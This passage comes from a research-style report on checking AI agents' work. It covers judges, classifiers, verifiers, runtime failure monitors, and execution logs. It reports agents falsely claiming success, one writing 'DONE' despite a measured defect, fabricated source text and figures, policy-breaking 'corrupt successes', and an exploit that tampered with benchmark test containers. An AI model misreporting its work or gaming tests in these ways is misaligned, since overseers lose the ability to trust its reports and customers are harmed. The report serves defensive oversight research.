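Advani's explanation is that judges rely on confident language. On a 0-to-1 scale of how likely a run was to be complete, three of the judges scored runs with success phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that admitted failure. That gap doesn't prove much by itself, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure in the closing message as confident claims, and nothing else changed. This flipped the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 cases each.

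Confident wording therefore misleads judges, but it can't be the main problem, since removing the closing message helped so little. A more likely reason judges miss failures is that the trace often looks normal. In most of the airline failures that Reddy and colleagues studied, for example, no tool returned an error. To detect such a failure, the judge has to work out that a valid-looking call broke a rule or used the wrong value.

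Advani got better results by training much simpler classifiers, which count words and pairs of words in the closing message. On tasks outside the training data, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and a neural network trained for the same purpose did no better.

Part of that score may come from how the labels are defined. Every false success contains a success phrase by definition, but a real success may not, because sometimes the correct outcome is a refusal or a transfer. A classifier can therefore score higher by detecting the phrase. Advani removed the 30 most useful words, and the AUROC fell by only 0.001. But in that test the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, so the classifier might have recognised tasks that agents often fail.

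Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, a classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because false successes were more common in the judge's test runs. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of the judge's runs and about 7% of the classifier's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could find only about 22% of them. The classifier is still useful, since half of its flags were correct and it takes about a millisecond per run.

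The classifiers don't transfer well between domains. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.83 for the simplest classifier, but a more complex one got worse. A classifier recognised only 10 of 50 false successes that GPT-4o had created by rewriting honest messages. A company could use a classifier to choose which runs to inspect, provided it keeps labelling its own runs.

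On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95. Unlike the τ²-bench figures, these compare false successes with admitted failures. Every run in the comparison had failed, so a judge asked whether the task was complete should have answered "no" each time. The judges also saw only the names of the calls, without arguments or results. The classifier was predicting whether a failed agent had written "success" or "fail", which anyone can look up. These two figures are therefore almost no evidence of how well either method would catch a false claim among true ones.

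### Measuring before claiming

A harness can also refuse a claim of completion until the agent has examined its result. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested this rule in computer-aided design, where a program can measure the product exactly. Agents built on four models each wrote code to make 13 mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and made each part three times. The researchers counted a silent failure when the agent claimed to be done and had produced a valid solid with at least one wrong property.

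The study compared four arrangements, with 156 attempts in each. In the first, the agent wrote the code once and never saw a measurement. In two others, the harness ran each version of the code and returned the part's dimensions, but not the target values or a verdict. One of these let the agent claim completion while submitting new, unmeasured code, while the other required the agent to see measurements of its final version first. In the last, the same model played planner, coder and checker, and the checker decided whether to claim completion.

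| | No measurements | Measurements, optional before claiming | Measurements, required before claiming | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 22 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Claims that were true | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Attempts with a correct part | 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |

The two middle columns differ only in the rule about claiming. The fall from 14 to 5 silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), and one of the four models got slightly worse. The researchers also ran the optional-measurement attempts for two of the models three months later than the others. The rise in true claims is far too large to be chance. The true-claim measure also takes into account false claims about parts that never became valid solids, which the silent-failure count leaves out.

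Agents claimed completion in 98% of attempts without measurements and in 81% when they had to measure first. The separate checker claimed completion in only 57%. It did not claim completion for 11 correct parts, and most of its other unclaimed attempts had produced no valid solid.

Requiring a measurement doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. In one of the five remaining silent failures, the agent made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole should have been 30 mm deep but measured 15 mm. In its final reply, the agent noted that the hole was half the required length but still ended with "DONE".

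Under the same rule, the harness would reject the hotel agent's closing message unless the agent had looked up both the booking and the refund since its last change. The harness then needs a definition of what counts as a lookup. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) offers one for command-line tasks. After the result exists, the agent must get outside evidence about at least one requirement, for example by running a test or querying the service. Writing that the result "looks correct" doesn't count, and neither does calling the tool that ends the task.

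*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which agents can only propose that a task is complete. A read-only verifier decides whether to accept, and unclear cases stay blocked. The verifier's checks succeeded in 1,791 of 1,800 recorded events. The design is sensible, but there is not yet evidence that it improves results, because only 17 events came from real use and nobody measured how many tasks were done correctly.

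### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

Advani's judges could only read what they were given, but several systems from 2026 let the judge inspect the environment. Shi, Wang and colleagues' *AJ-Bench* (2026) measured the benefit on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office programs. They recreated the state at the end of each file, database and office run and gave the judges tools to explore it. Compared with reading alone, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13, but only to 0.72.

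Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a more careful verifier for agents that operate phones and computers. It works in four stages:

1. It looks around the device to learn which apps, folders and databases exist.
2. It turns the user's request into separate requirements, such as "exactly one new video exists".
3. It reads files, databases and screens to check each requirement, and chooses the next check based on what is still open.
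4. Fixed rules mark each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. One reading of stored data is enough for "met", while "unmet" takes two separate checks that agree.

A supervisor can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. In one case, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler checks accepted the run, but the list of stored media showed the extra clips.

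The table compares VeriCUA with a judge that sees the request and the final screenshot, and with a test script that a model writes for each task.

| | Phone tasks | Desktop tasks | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted: screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed runs accepted: generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failed runs accepted: VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
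| Successful runs accepted: VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Runs VeriCUA left undecided | 18% | 22% | 30% |

Across the three settings, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports. Some of the improvement comes from caution, since undecided runs counted as rejections. With scientific software, VeriCUA rejected or left open 40% of the runs that had succeeded, all of which a person would have to review. The improvement is also measured against a weak baseline, a judge that sees a single screenshot. Better evidence that access matters is that VeriCUA decided 45% of the phone runs when it was limited to the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no additional wrong acceptances.

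Sun and colleagues' verifier never changes the device. Other verifiers operate the interface themselves to settle open questions. For example, a separate system also named *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a helper that explores the live screen. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier checking whether an agent had switched on "Do Not Disturb". The screenshots were inconclusive, so the verifier looked in the live system and confirmed that the task had failed. It opened the wrong pop-up window along the way and had to close it, which was harmless. But a verifier that can click can also cancel a booking, so one that checks the hotel agent's work should have read-only access.

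The strongest results come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). Their system, Sauron, starts from a list of criteria and can query both the final state and the trace. One model investigates and proposes specific claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate step fetches that source and checks the claim, and only confirmed claims can support a verdict. In one run, a user asked an agent to track a month's spending. The saved report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the trace showed that the account data contained $1,832.48.

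The researchers tested Sauron and four other verifiers on 100 runs of a personal assistant, with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 here measures how well a verifier finds unmet criteria, and a verifier that marked every criterion unmet would score about 0.46.

| Verifier | Can inspect | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 |
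| Archipelago | Final state | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | Agent's response only | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 |

In a second test, the researchers planted faults in 637 runs. Sauron caught 97% of them and raised a false alarm on 2% of matching runs without a fault. Checking one assistant run cost about $3, compared with $0.76 for Autorubric.

These results counter much of the case against judges. The same model that did poorly when it saw only the agent's response did very well when it had good access to the evidence. But access isn't enough, because Agent-as-a-Judge had as much as Sauron and scored barely better than it would have by marking everything unmet. Sauron worked from criteria that others had written, about 26 per run, and a hotel company would have to write its own. None of these systems has been tested on Advani's set of false successes, so newer models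 may account for some of the apparent improvement.

### A correct result reached the wrong way

The opposite error is to accept a run because the final state is right, even though the agent broke a rule along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such a run a "corrupt success". For example, if the hotel agent cancelled the right booking without asking for a confirmation that company policy requires, the database would look the same as if it had asked.

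Three models served airline and retail customers in τ-bench, and a success counted only if the run also passed six checks. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe those rules correctly, do what it said it was doing, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer every question.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, final result only | 79% | 61% | 68% |
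| Retail, with the six checks | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, final result only | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, with the six checks | 44% | 30% | 9% |

By this standard, between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes were corrupt, and Mistral fell from second place to third in retail. A stricter test required an agent to succeed in all four attempts at a task. GPT-5 did so on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the checks.

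Broken rules made up 24–35% of the violations in the airline runs, depending on the model. The rest were mainly false statements, such as misquoting a policy, inventing a flight detail or promising an action and not taking it. These can harm a customer, but a single misstatement counts as much here as an unauthorised refund. He and colleagues counted only violations of formal rules, and by their figures about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.6's airline successes broke one. That figure is probably closer to how often agents use forbidden procedures, although the model and the rules were different.

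Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and people who reviewed all 131 corrupt airline successes confirmed about 94–95% of them. This seems to conflict with Advani's results, but the task was easier than the one Advani's judges had, because the text GPT-5 read contained both the broken rule and the action or statement that broke it. GPT-5 also had the company's policy and the correct solution. The review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, including in GPT-5's own runs.

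An agent can get the right answer without doing the task. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested models that extract values from component datasheets at the chip maker Infineon. One model gave correct values with made-up source text without opening the datasheet, because a setting meant to enforce the answer's format had blocked all tool calls. The run passed the check on the values, and only the log of tool calls revealed the problem.

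Ye and Lin then wrote one rule that flags a run if the agent never navigated the document, and another that flags it if the agent never searched the text or extracted a table. The rules flagged none of 207 clean runs, so the false-alarm rate is probably below about 1.5%. They caught all 50 planted faults, but Ye and Lin had made those faults by removing exactly the calls that the rules check for. Nobody has measured how often the rules catch an agent that opens the document and still gets the value wrong.

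Checking how an agent did a task requires the trace, because many actions leave no evidence in the final state. Of Sanayei and colleagues' criteria, 411 concerned the process, such as whether the agent had consulted the right account before reporting a total. Sauron's F1 on these criteria was 0.97, while the two verifiers that were given only the final state scored 0.90 and 0.88.

### What a passed test establishes

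A passed test shows only that the properties it checked held in the system it examined when it ran. Like a postcondition, it covers only what its author thought to check. For instance, a test that finds the $240 refund doesn't show that the customer agreed to the cancellation.

Even careful tests can miss failures. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote 122 checks for their 13 parts and later made them stricter. When they regraded 519 attempts with the stricter checks, 18 changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The original checks had passed an 8 mm plate with holes only 5 mm deep because they did not measure hole depth.

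A test can also reject correct work. In the same study, an engineer graded 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts, and most of the disagreements with those verdicts concerned one bracket whose description had two reasonable readings. Sun and colleagues found that the official test was wrong in about 18 of the 28 desktop runs that it failed but VeriCUA accepted.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collects further examples from well-known benchmarks. Software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and marked 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review, but 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

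Most everyday tasks come without a test. Veritas has a model write one before the agent starts. The model gets a list of what the test can read and an instruction to trust the database over the conversation when they conflict. In one customer-service run, a simpler system's test accepted an identity check because the customer had mentioned a date of birth. Veritas's test rejected the run because the database contained no record of the check.

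On τ²-bench, Veritas's tests agreed with the official verdicts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven general coding agents given the same job. The researchers had designed Veritas partly on those tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks they had not used in the design, its kappa was 0.47 and its tests accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official tests tend to have the opposite problem of accepting wrong work. Because generated tests can reject correct work, a failed one gives a supervisor reason to look at the run but doesn't prove that the agent failed.

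A passed test is also weak evidence that the task was done if the agent could have interfered with the test. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Those benchmarks ran their tests inside a container that the agent or its code could modify, and used the output without verifying it. The hotel agent's test should run on a separate machine and query the payment processor through an account that the agent can't use.

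## Warning signs of failure during a run

A check at the end of a run can show that the hotel agent refunded the wrong customer, but by then the money is gone. A monitor that reads the trace step by step could raise an alert earlier, if the trace contains signs of trouble while there is still time to act.

The simplest signs are those the harness already records, such as repeated actions, failed calls and results that contain nothing new. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked signals like these in a team of three agents: one directed the work, one searched the web and one ran code. In one run, the directing agent repeated the same search for a poem and kept reopening the same pages. Every call succeeded, so counting errors would have missed the loop, but counting repeated actions revealed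 it.

### Which signals show which failures

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared several kinds of signal on runs by small or older models, mostly with planted failures. The main monitor learns only from healthy runs. At each step it predicts what the next step should look like, including its text, tool, timing and token probabilities, and measures how far the real step departs from the prediction. It adds up these surprises in a running total:

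Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t compared with healthy runs, and κ is a fixed allowance subtracted at each step. If κ were 0.5 and every step had a surprise of 1, the total would reach 5 after ten steps, even though no single step stood out.

The table shows which signals caught each type of failure. The percentages come from different sets of runs, so small differences between them mean little.

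| Failure | Signals that show it | Signals that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Repeated or alternating actions; surprise total (48–100% caught) | Error counts, if each repeated call succeeds |
| Tool-error cascade | Streaks of failed calls; surprise total (17–100%) | Check on the format of tool results (0%) |
| Drift from the goal | Language-model judge (21 of 21); surprise total, if the drift is sudden (66–86% in four of five sets) | Surprise total, if the drift is slow |
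| Fabrication | Recomputing the agent's totals from tool results (26 of 26 provoked cases) | Surprise total (1 of 3 natural cases) |
| Early stopping | Check for a final step that is empty or only a tool call (7 of 7) | Surprise total |
| Corrupted input | Check on the format of tool results (46%) | Judge (18%); surprise total for wrong documents (0–20%); every signal in the trace, if the value is wrong but plausible |

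No single signal detects every type of failure in the table. The judge is good at detecting drift but poor at detecting corrupted input, so it helps to pair it with the surprise total, which caught every case of corrupted input on the same set of runs. The checks for fabrication and early stopping take a few lines of ordinary code.

The surprise total takes time to grow, so it helps more when a run continues long after the failure begins. It caught 9 percentage points more failures than a method with no memory when at most three steps remained, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. In a collection of runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the decisive error. Dubey's monitor caught 4.8% of failures in that collection with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, which is no better than raising alerts at random.

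Each agent also needs its own threshold. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and used it on another, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.53. After recalibration on the second model, the AUROC was 0.89.

### How PrefixGuard works

PrefixGuard is a monitor that learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. It needs to know only how each training run ended. The version that Huang and colleagues published in September 2026 has five parts:

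1. Structured step records. A language model looks at a few sample traces and proposes how to extract the same fields from every step: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. From then on an ordinary program does the extraction, so monitoring needs no further calls to a language model.
2. Learned event types. The program converts each record into word frequencies, and a small neural network sorts the records into 16 or 32 event types. Nobody defines these types in advance. The network learns whatever grouping helps to predict failure.
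3. Risk score. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, reads the events and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps.
4. Threshold. The program takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and places the threshold so that about 10% of them exceed it. For τ²-Bench, which had 718 such runs, the threshold sits just above the 648th-lowest score.
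5. State machine. The program merges event histories with similar risks into a small diagram of states, so that a person can follow the path a run took.

During training, the target at step t is 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, where T is the last step, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hotel agent cancels the wrong booking at step 4 and the run ends in failure at step 12. With H = 3, the target is 1 only from step 9 onwards. The monitor therefore learns to recognise that a failed run is about to end, rather than to recognise the mistake itself.

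Other researchers have tried different targets. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes a model that uses whole-run outcomes to learn which turns contain evidence of failure, and a stopping rule that lets the user trade accuracy for earlier alerts. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) targets the first critical error that the agent never corrects and treats the steps before it as sound. This target is closer to what a supervisor wants to know, but someone has to locate the error in every failed training run.

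Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks with several values of H. Recall averaged over those values ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. With missed failures counted as zero, the average lead was 15–39% of the run's length, compared with 3–12% for older methods. The table shows the two extreme settings of H.

| | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
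|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure within 3 steps: recall | 51% | 99.7% | 74% | 96% |
| Failure within 3 steps: lead | 4% | 17% | 6% | 22% |
| Failure at any later point: recall | 66% | 88% | 70% | 88% |
| Failure at any later point: lead | 40% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

A WebArena run has about nine steps, so a lead of 4% is less than half a step. Training the monitor to predict failure at any later point gives much more warning, but on τ²-Bench it then misses 12% of failures, up from almost none. The false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench was also slightly above target, at 10.8–13.1%.

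For comparison, the researchers gave 200 partial runs to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, with no training examples, and asked it to estimate the risk of failure within three steps. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score the share of steps that are at risk. On SkillsBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.08, compared with 0.09 for guessing and 0.59 for PrefixGuard. On TerminalBench, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.07 for guessing and 0.56 for PrefixGuard. It scored higher on WebArena (0.45) and τ²-Bench (0.40), but still below PrefixGuard's 0.84 and 0.70.

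The comparison put the judge at a disadvantage. A judge that noticed the hotel agent's mistake at step 4 would lose points for it, because the target is still 0 at that step. PrefixGuard was also trained on thousands of runs, from which it could learn when failing runs tend to end. Still, the result shows that simply asking a general model "is this run about to fail?" at every step is a poor substitute for a trained monitor, and it requires a model call each time.

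The state machine keeps about 91% of the risk score's performance and shows where two runs diverged. In one example, two agents trying to restore a customer's picture messaging began the same way. One run entered a high-risk state at step 13 of 20 and again at step 19, after the agent had repeated several repairs while leaving the phone on a 2G network. The other agent switched the phone to a faster network, and its run stayed in a low-risk state until the messages worked.

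### Hard tasks and failing runs

Every task in PrefixGuard's test runs also appeared in its training runs, so part of what it learned may be which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured its performance on unseen tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an AUROC pooled across tasks can be. An agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A monitor that never looks at the runs could give every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. Its AUROC would be 0.90 across all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score.

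In the large collections the researchers studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind a typical AUROC are between runs on different tasks or by different models. They therefore measured AUROC within each task, comparing only runs by the same model. For older Llama models on coding tasks, it was 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50. Dubey's monitor eventually reached 0.55–0.57 on the same Qwen runs. The researchers didn't test PrefixGuard.

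Stronger models failed less predictably. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC for predicting failure was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If the pattern holds for current frontier models, their failures will be even harder to predict during a run.

Another common practice can make monitors look better than they are. Researchers often report performance at a percentage of the run, such as 25%, but nobody knows during a run how long it will last. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Li and colleagues also measured progress as a percentage in *Last Step Matters*, and found that the agent's own confidence was a weak predictor until the final step. Models are also slow to notice when they are going to fail. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that after using 60% of their budget on puzzles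 they went on to fail, models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and found that stopping doubtful ones early didn't free enough computing budget to solve more tasks. To do so, early stopping would have needed a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, far above what any monitor achieved early in a run. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked much better. In one comparison, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, against 53 when it took tasks in turn.

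That requirement applies when the goal is to save computation. A supervisor who wants to prevent a wrong refund can use a weaker monitor if an alert triggers only a quick database lookup.

### How many alerts are real

In the earlier scoring example, the travel company's agent got 50 of 1,000 cancellations (5%) wrong. If the monitor's recall is 70% instead of 80%, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, it flags 35 of the failures and 95 of the successes, so only 27% of its 130 alerts are real. In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate,

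precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Of the τ²-Bench runs used to test PrefixGuard, 34% failed. At that failure rate, 78% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. Precision measured on a hard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a reliable agent in daily use. For half of the alerts to be correct in daily use, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate to 3.7% without losing recall.

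Li, Yan and colleagues studied warnings in a team of three agents that attempted 165 research questions and failed to produce a usable answer to 67. At least one warning appeared in 56 of the 67 failed runs. The published counts imply that warnings also appeared in 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer, a false-alarm rate of 28%. In one of those 27 runs, three attempts to run code failed, but the agents gave an answer that their sources supported.

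Two-thirds of the runs with warnings failed, but 41% of all runs failed. If the overall failure rate were 5%, only about one in seven runs with warnings would fail. Some of the 27 warnings may still have been justified, because a "usable" answer here isn't necessarily correct. In a sample of 30 usable answers, 12 were correct.

In the failed runs with a warning, the agents used on average 58% of their tokens after the first warning. This is an upper limit on what stopping at that point could save. The researchers also tried having the agents respond to warnings by varying their searches or opening a source before answering. With only ten tasks and one failure that followed a warning, the trial was too small to show whether this helps.

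### Repairing a run automatically

Exact checks can avoid most false alarms. Dubey wrote one that recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. On 120 new runs, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs. On an earlier set of runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of correct runs. The checks work only where someone can specify the required calls and the total can be computed from the tool results.

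When a check failed, the harness rolled the conversation back to the last step that had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. Dubey compared several messages on 55 failed runs, with three attempts each.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
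| The check's finding, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45% of failures and raised success across the 120 runs in that experiment from 52% to 73%. It was the only message that beat a plain second attempt by clearly more than chance after accounting for all the comparisons. Giving the agent the values did no better, even though they included the correct total in about half the cases.

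These tasks involved gathering facts and calculating, so the harness could safely repeat the steps, which it could not do with a refund. Retrying also fails when the tool itself is broken. In a small live test with five types of planted failure, retries fixed only drift from the goal, and did so in four of five runs.

The statistical monitor, which had no part in these repairs, did poorly on fabrications that arose naturally. In 30 runs without planted failures, agents invented figures three times, and the monitor caught one. It tended to score failures as safer than successes (AUROC 0.31–0.42), and even after recalibration it flagged 36% of healthy runs. Dubey planned a larger study that needed at least ten fabrications, but only two occurred. Most of the evidence that the recomputing check catches fabrications comes from runs in which Dubey provoked them.

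*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead guides the agent without undoing any steps. A language model examines each proposed action and the last five turns. If the action is invalid, Sentry has the agent rewrite it. If the agent is looping, stalled or relying on unsupported claims, Sentry gives it a description of the problem and up to five lessons from earlier repairs. Sentry then reviews the next ten turns and saves a new lesson only if the agent recovered.

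By its own assessment, Sentry resolved 81.7% of the 939 failures it detected. The rate was 92.6% for invalid actions, which are easy to correct, but 64.0% for loops and stalls and 34.0% for stalls on long coding tasks. Because some of these agents would have recovered without help, the researchers also took 200 points where Sentry stepped in and continued the run twice from each, once with its guidance and once without.

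With guidance, 60.5% of the agents recovered from the immediate problem, compared with 33.5% without it. The final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. Two continuations of the same run can differ by chance, so Sentry may not have caused every difference in score.

Much of Sentry's benefit depends on checking whether the agent needs help. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent's average score was 0.17 without Sentry and 0.47 with it. When the researchers removed the check, the score fell to 0.14, lower than without Sentry.

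An older system uses a fixed rule to warn the agent when a page hasn't changed after an action. In one task, the warning ended a fruitless series of searches. In another, the agent had correctly selected a product's options, which doesn't change the page. After the warning, it left the page, lost the selections and bought the wrong version.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, both as the agent and inside Sentry. The gains also held for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Sentry increased token use by 54%.

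### Errors that agents fix themselves

If a third of agents recover without guidance, a supervisor has to decide whether an error needs a response. Duan and colleagues studied this with ReInBench, a set of 1,259 runs by agents operating desktop programs and websites. Two language models proposed labels for the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) on their own.

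In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The agent recovered without help, so a supervisor would not have needed to step in immediately.

Agents recovered from 55% of errors on the desktop tasks and 33% on the web tasks. On the desktop tasks, the rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

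A supervisor can also learn from waiting to see whether the agent recovers. On the desktop tasks, the agent recovered from 55% of errors, and about half of those recoveries happened within two steps. Of every 100 errors, then, about 27 were fixed within two steps, and about 27 of the remaining 73 were fixed later. If the agent hasn't recovered after two steps, the chance that it will has fallen from 55% to about 38%.

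Agents can fail a task even after recovering from their errors. They completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, compared with 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none, so one uncorrected error is apparently enough to make most tasks fail.

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, at the moment an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It receives the task and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Several small models trained on past errors each make this prediction, and a language model assesses how hard the error will be to fix. ReCoF then combines the predictions, weighting them according to that assessment and which model the agent runs on.

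Across three agents, ReCoF identified 59–75% of the errors that the agent would not fix, compared with 44–57% for the language model alone. When ReCoF predicted that an agent needed help, it was right 70–72% of the time. PrefixGuard, retrained to answer the same question, did worse than ReCoF for every agent, but it had only 559 training examples.

A supervisor who followed ReCoF would still interrupt some agents needlessly and leave others stuck. Performance would probably be lower in live use, because a live monitor has to notice the error first, while the test starts from errors that people had already identified from the full run. The researchers also didn't intervene in any runs, so they could not measure whether acting on the predictions improves results.

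### What an interruption costs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, carried out interventions, with discouraging results. They trained a small model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded steps. That figure pools different tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. When the model predicted failure during a live run, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context.

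Interruptions lowered the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% or less on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7 points, and GLM-4.7 lost up to 4. All the losses came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Interrupted agents often abandoned a correct answer and started searching for another one, which triggered more interruptions.

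The researchers describe the trade-off with three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that fail without any intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of runs failed anyway. About 89% did, and in the full test the success rate rose by 2.8 points with warnings. For an agent that usually succeeds, the same intervention would do far more harm than good.

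Better prediction of failures would have limited benefit. On the document questions, stepping in only on runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but an agent that sends refunds can't do this.

Of the travel company's 130 alerts, 35 flag real failures and 95 flag good runs. If repair rescues 45% of the failures, as in Dubey's best result, it saves about 16 runs. The gain disappears if the interruptions ruin 16 of the good runs, or about 17%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching intervention on. With a 5% failure rate, 50 tasks would include only two or three failures, so this company would need a much larger pilot to estimate r.

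Intervening late does harm too. In the runs Li, Yan and colleagues studied, it mostly wasted tokens, but for the hotel agent the harm depends on its next action. If the agent has opened the wrong booking and is still reading, the supervisor can wait two or three steps to see whether it corrects itself. If its next call is a cancellation or a refund, the harness should hold the call and look up the booking. If the booking is the right one, the harness can release the call without telling the agent anything, so a false alarm causes only a short delay and can't lead the agent into a mistake.

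## What the execution log records and what it leaves out

If the hotel customer writes a week later that her refund never arrived, the company has to work out what happened from the execution log, the stored form of the trace. How much the company can learn depends on what the harness recorded during the run.

Suppose the company now has a separate agent for refunds, which the main agent calls when it needs one, and a rule that a person must approve any refund above $200. A usable entry for the refund call would have at least these fields:

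| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 5821, step 9 |
| Parent step | Step 7, the handover to the refund agent |
| Plan step | Plan version 1, item 2: "refund the money" |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund: booking 7714, $240 |
| Policy decision | Held under the $200 rule, approved by a named employee |
| Result from the tool | "ok", refund R-311 |
| Result the model read | The same, unchanged |
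| Times | Requested 12:00:16, approved 12:00:24, returned 12:00:25 |

Without a separate field for the policy decision, a reader could mistake a refund that the harness blocked for one that the payment processor rejected.

### Spans and OpenTelemetry

Tracing software usually stores such entries as spans. A span covers one operation and has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it, so a program can rebuild the run as a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, has conventions for AI agents that include names for common spans: "invoke_agent" for running an agent, "chat" for a call to a model and "execute_tool" for a tool call. With those names, the hotel run might look like this:

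```
 1 invoke_agent  main agent                  12:00:00–12:00:30
 2   chat          writes plan version 1     12:00:00–12:00:04
 3   execute_tool  list bookings             12:00:04–12:00:05
 4   chat                                    12:00:05–12:00:08
 5   execute_tool  cancel 7714: "cancelled"  12:00:08–12:00:10
 6   chat                                    12:00:10–12:00:13
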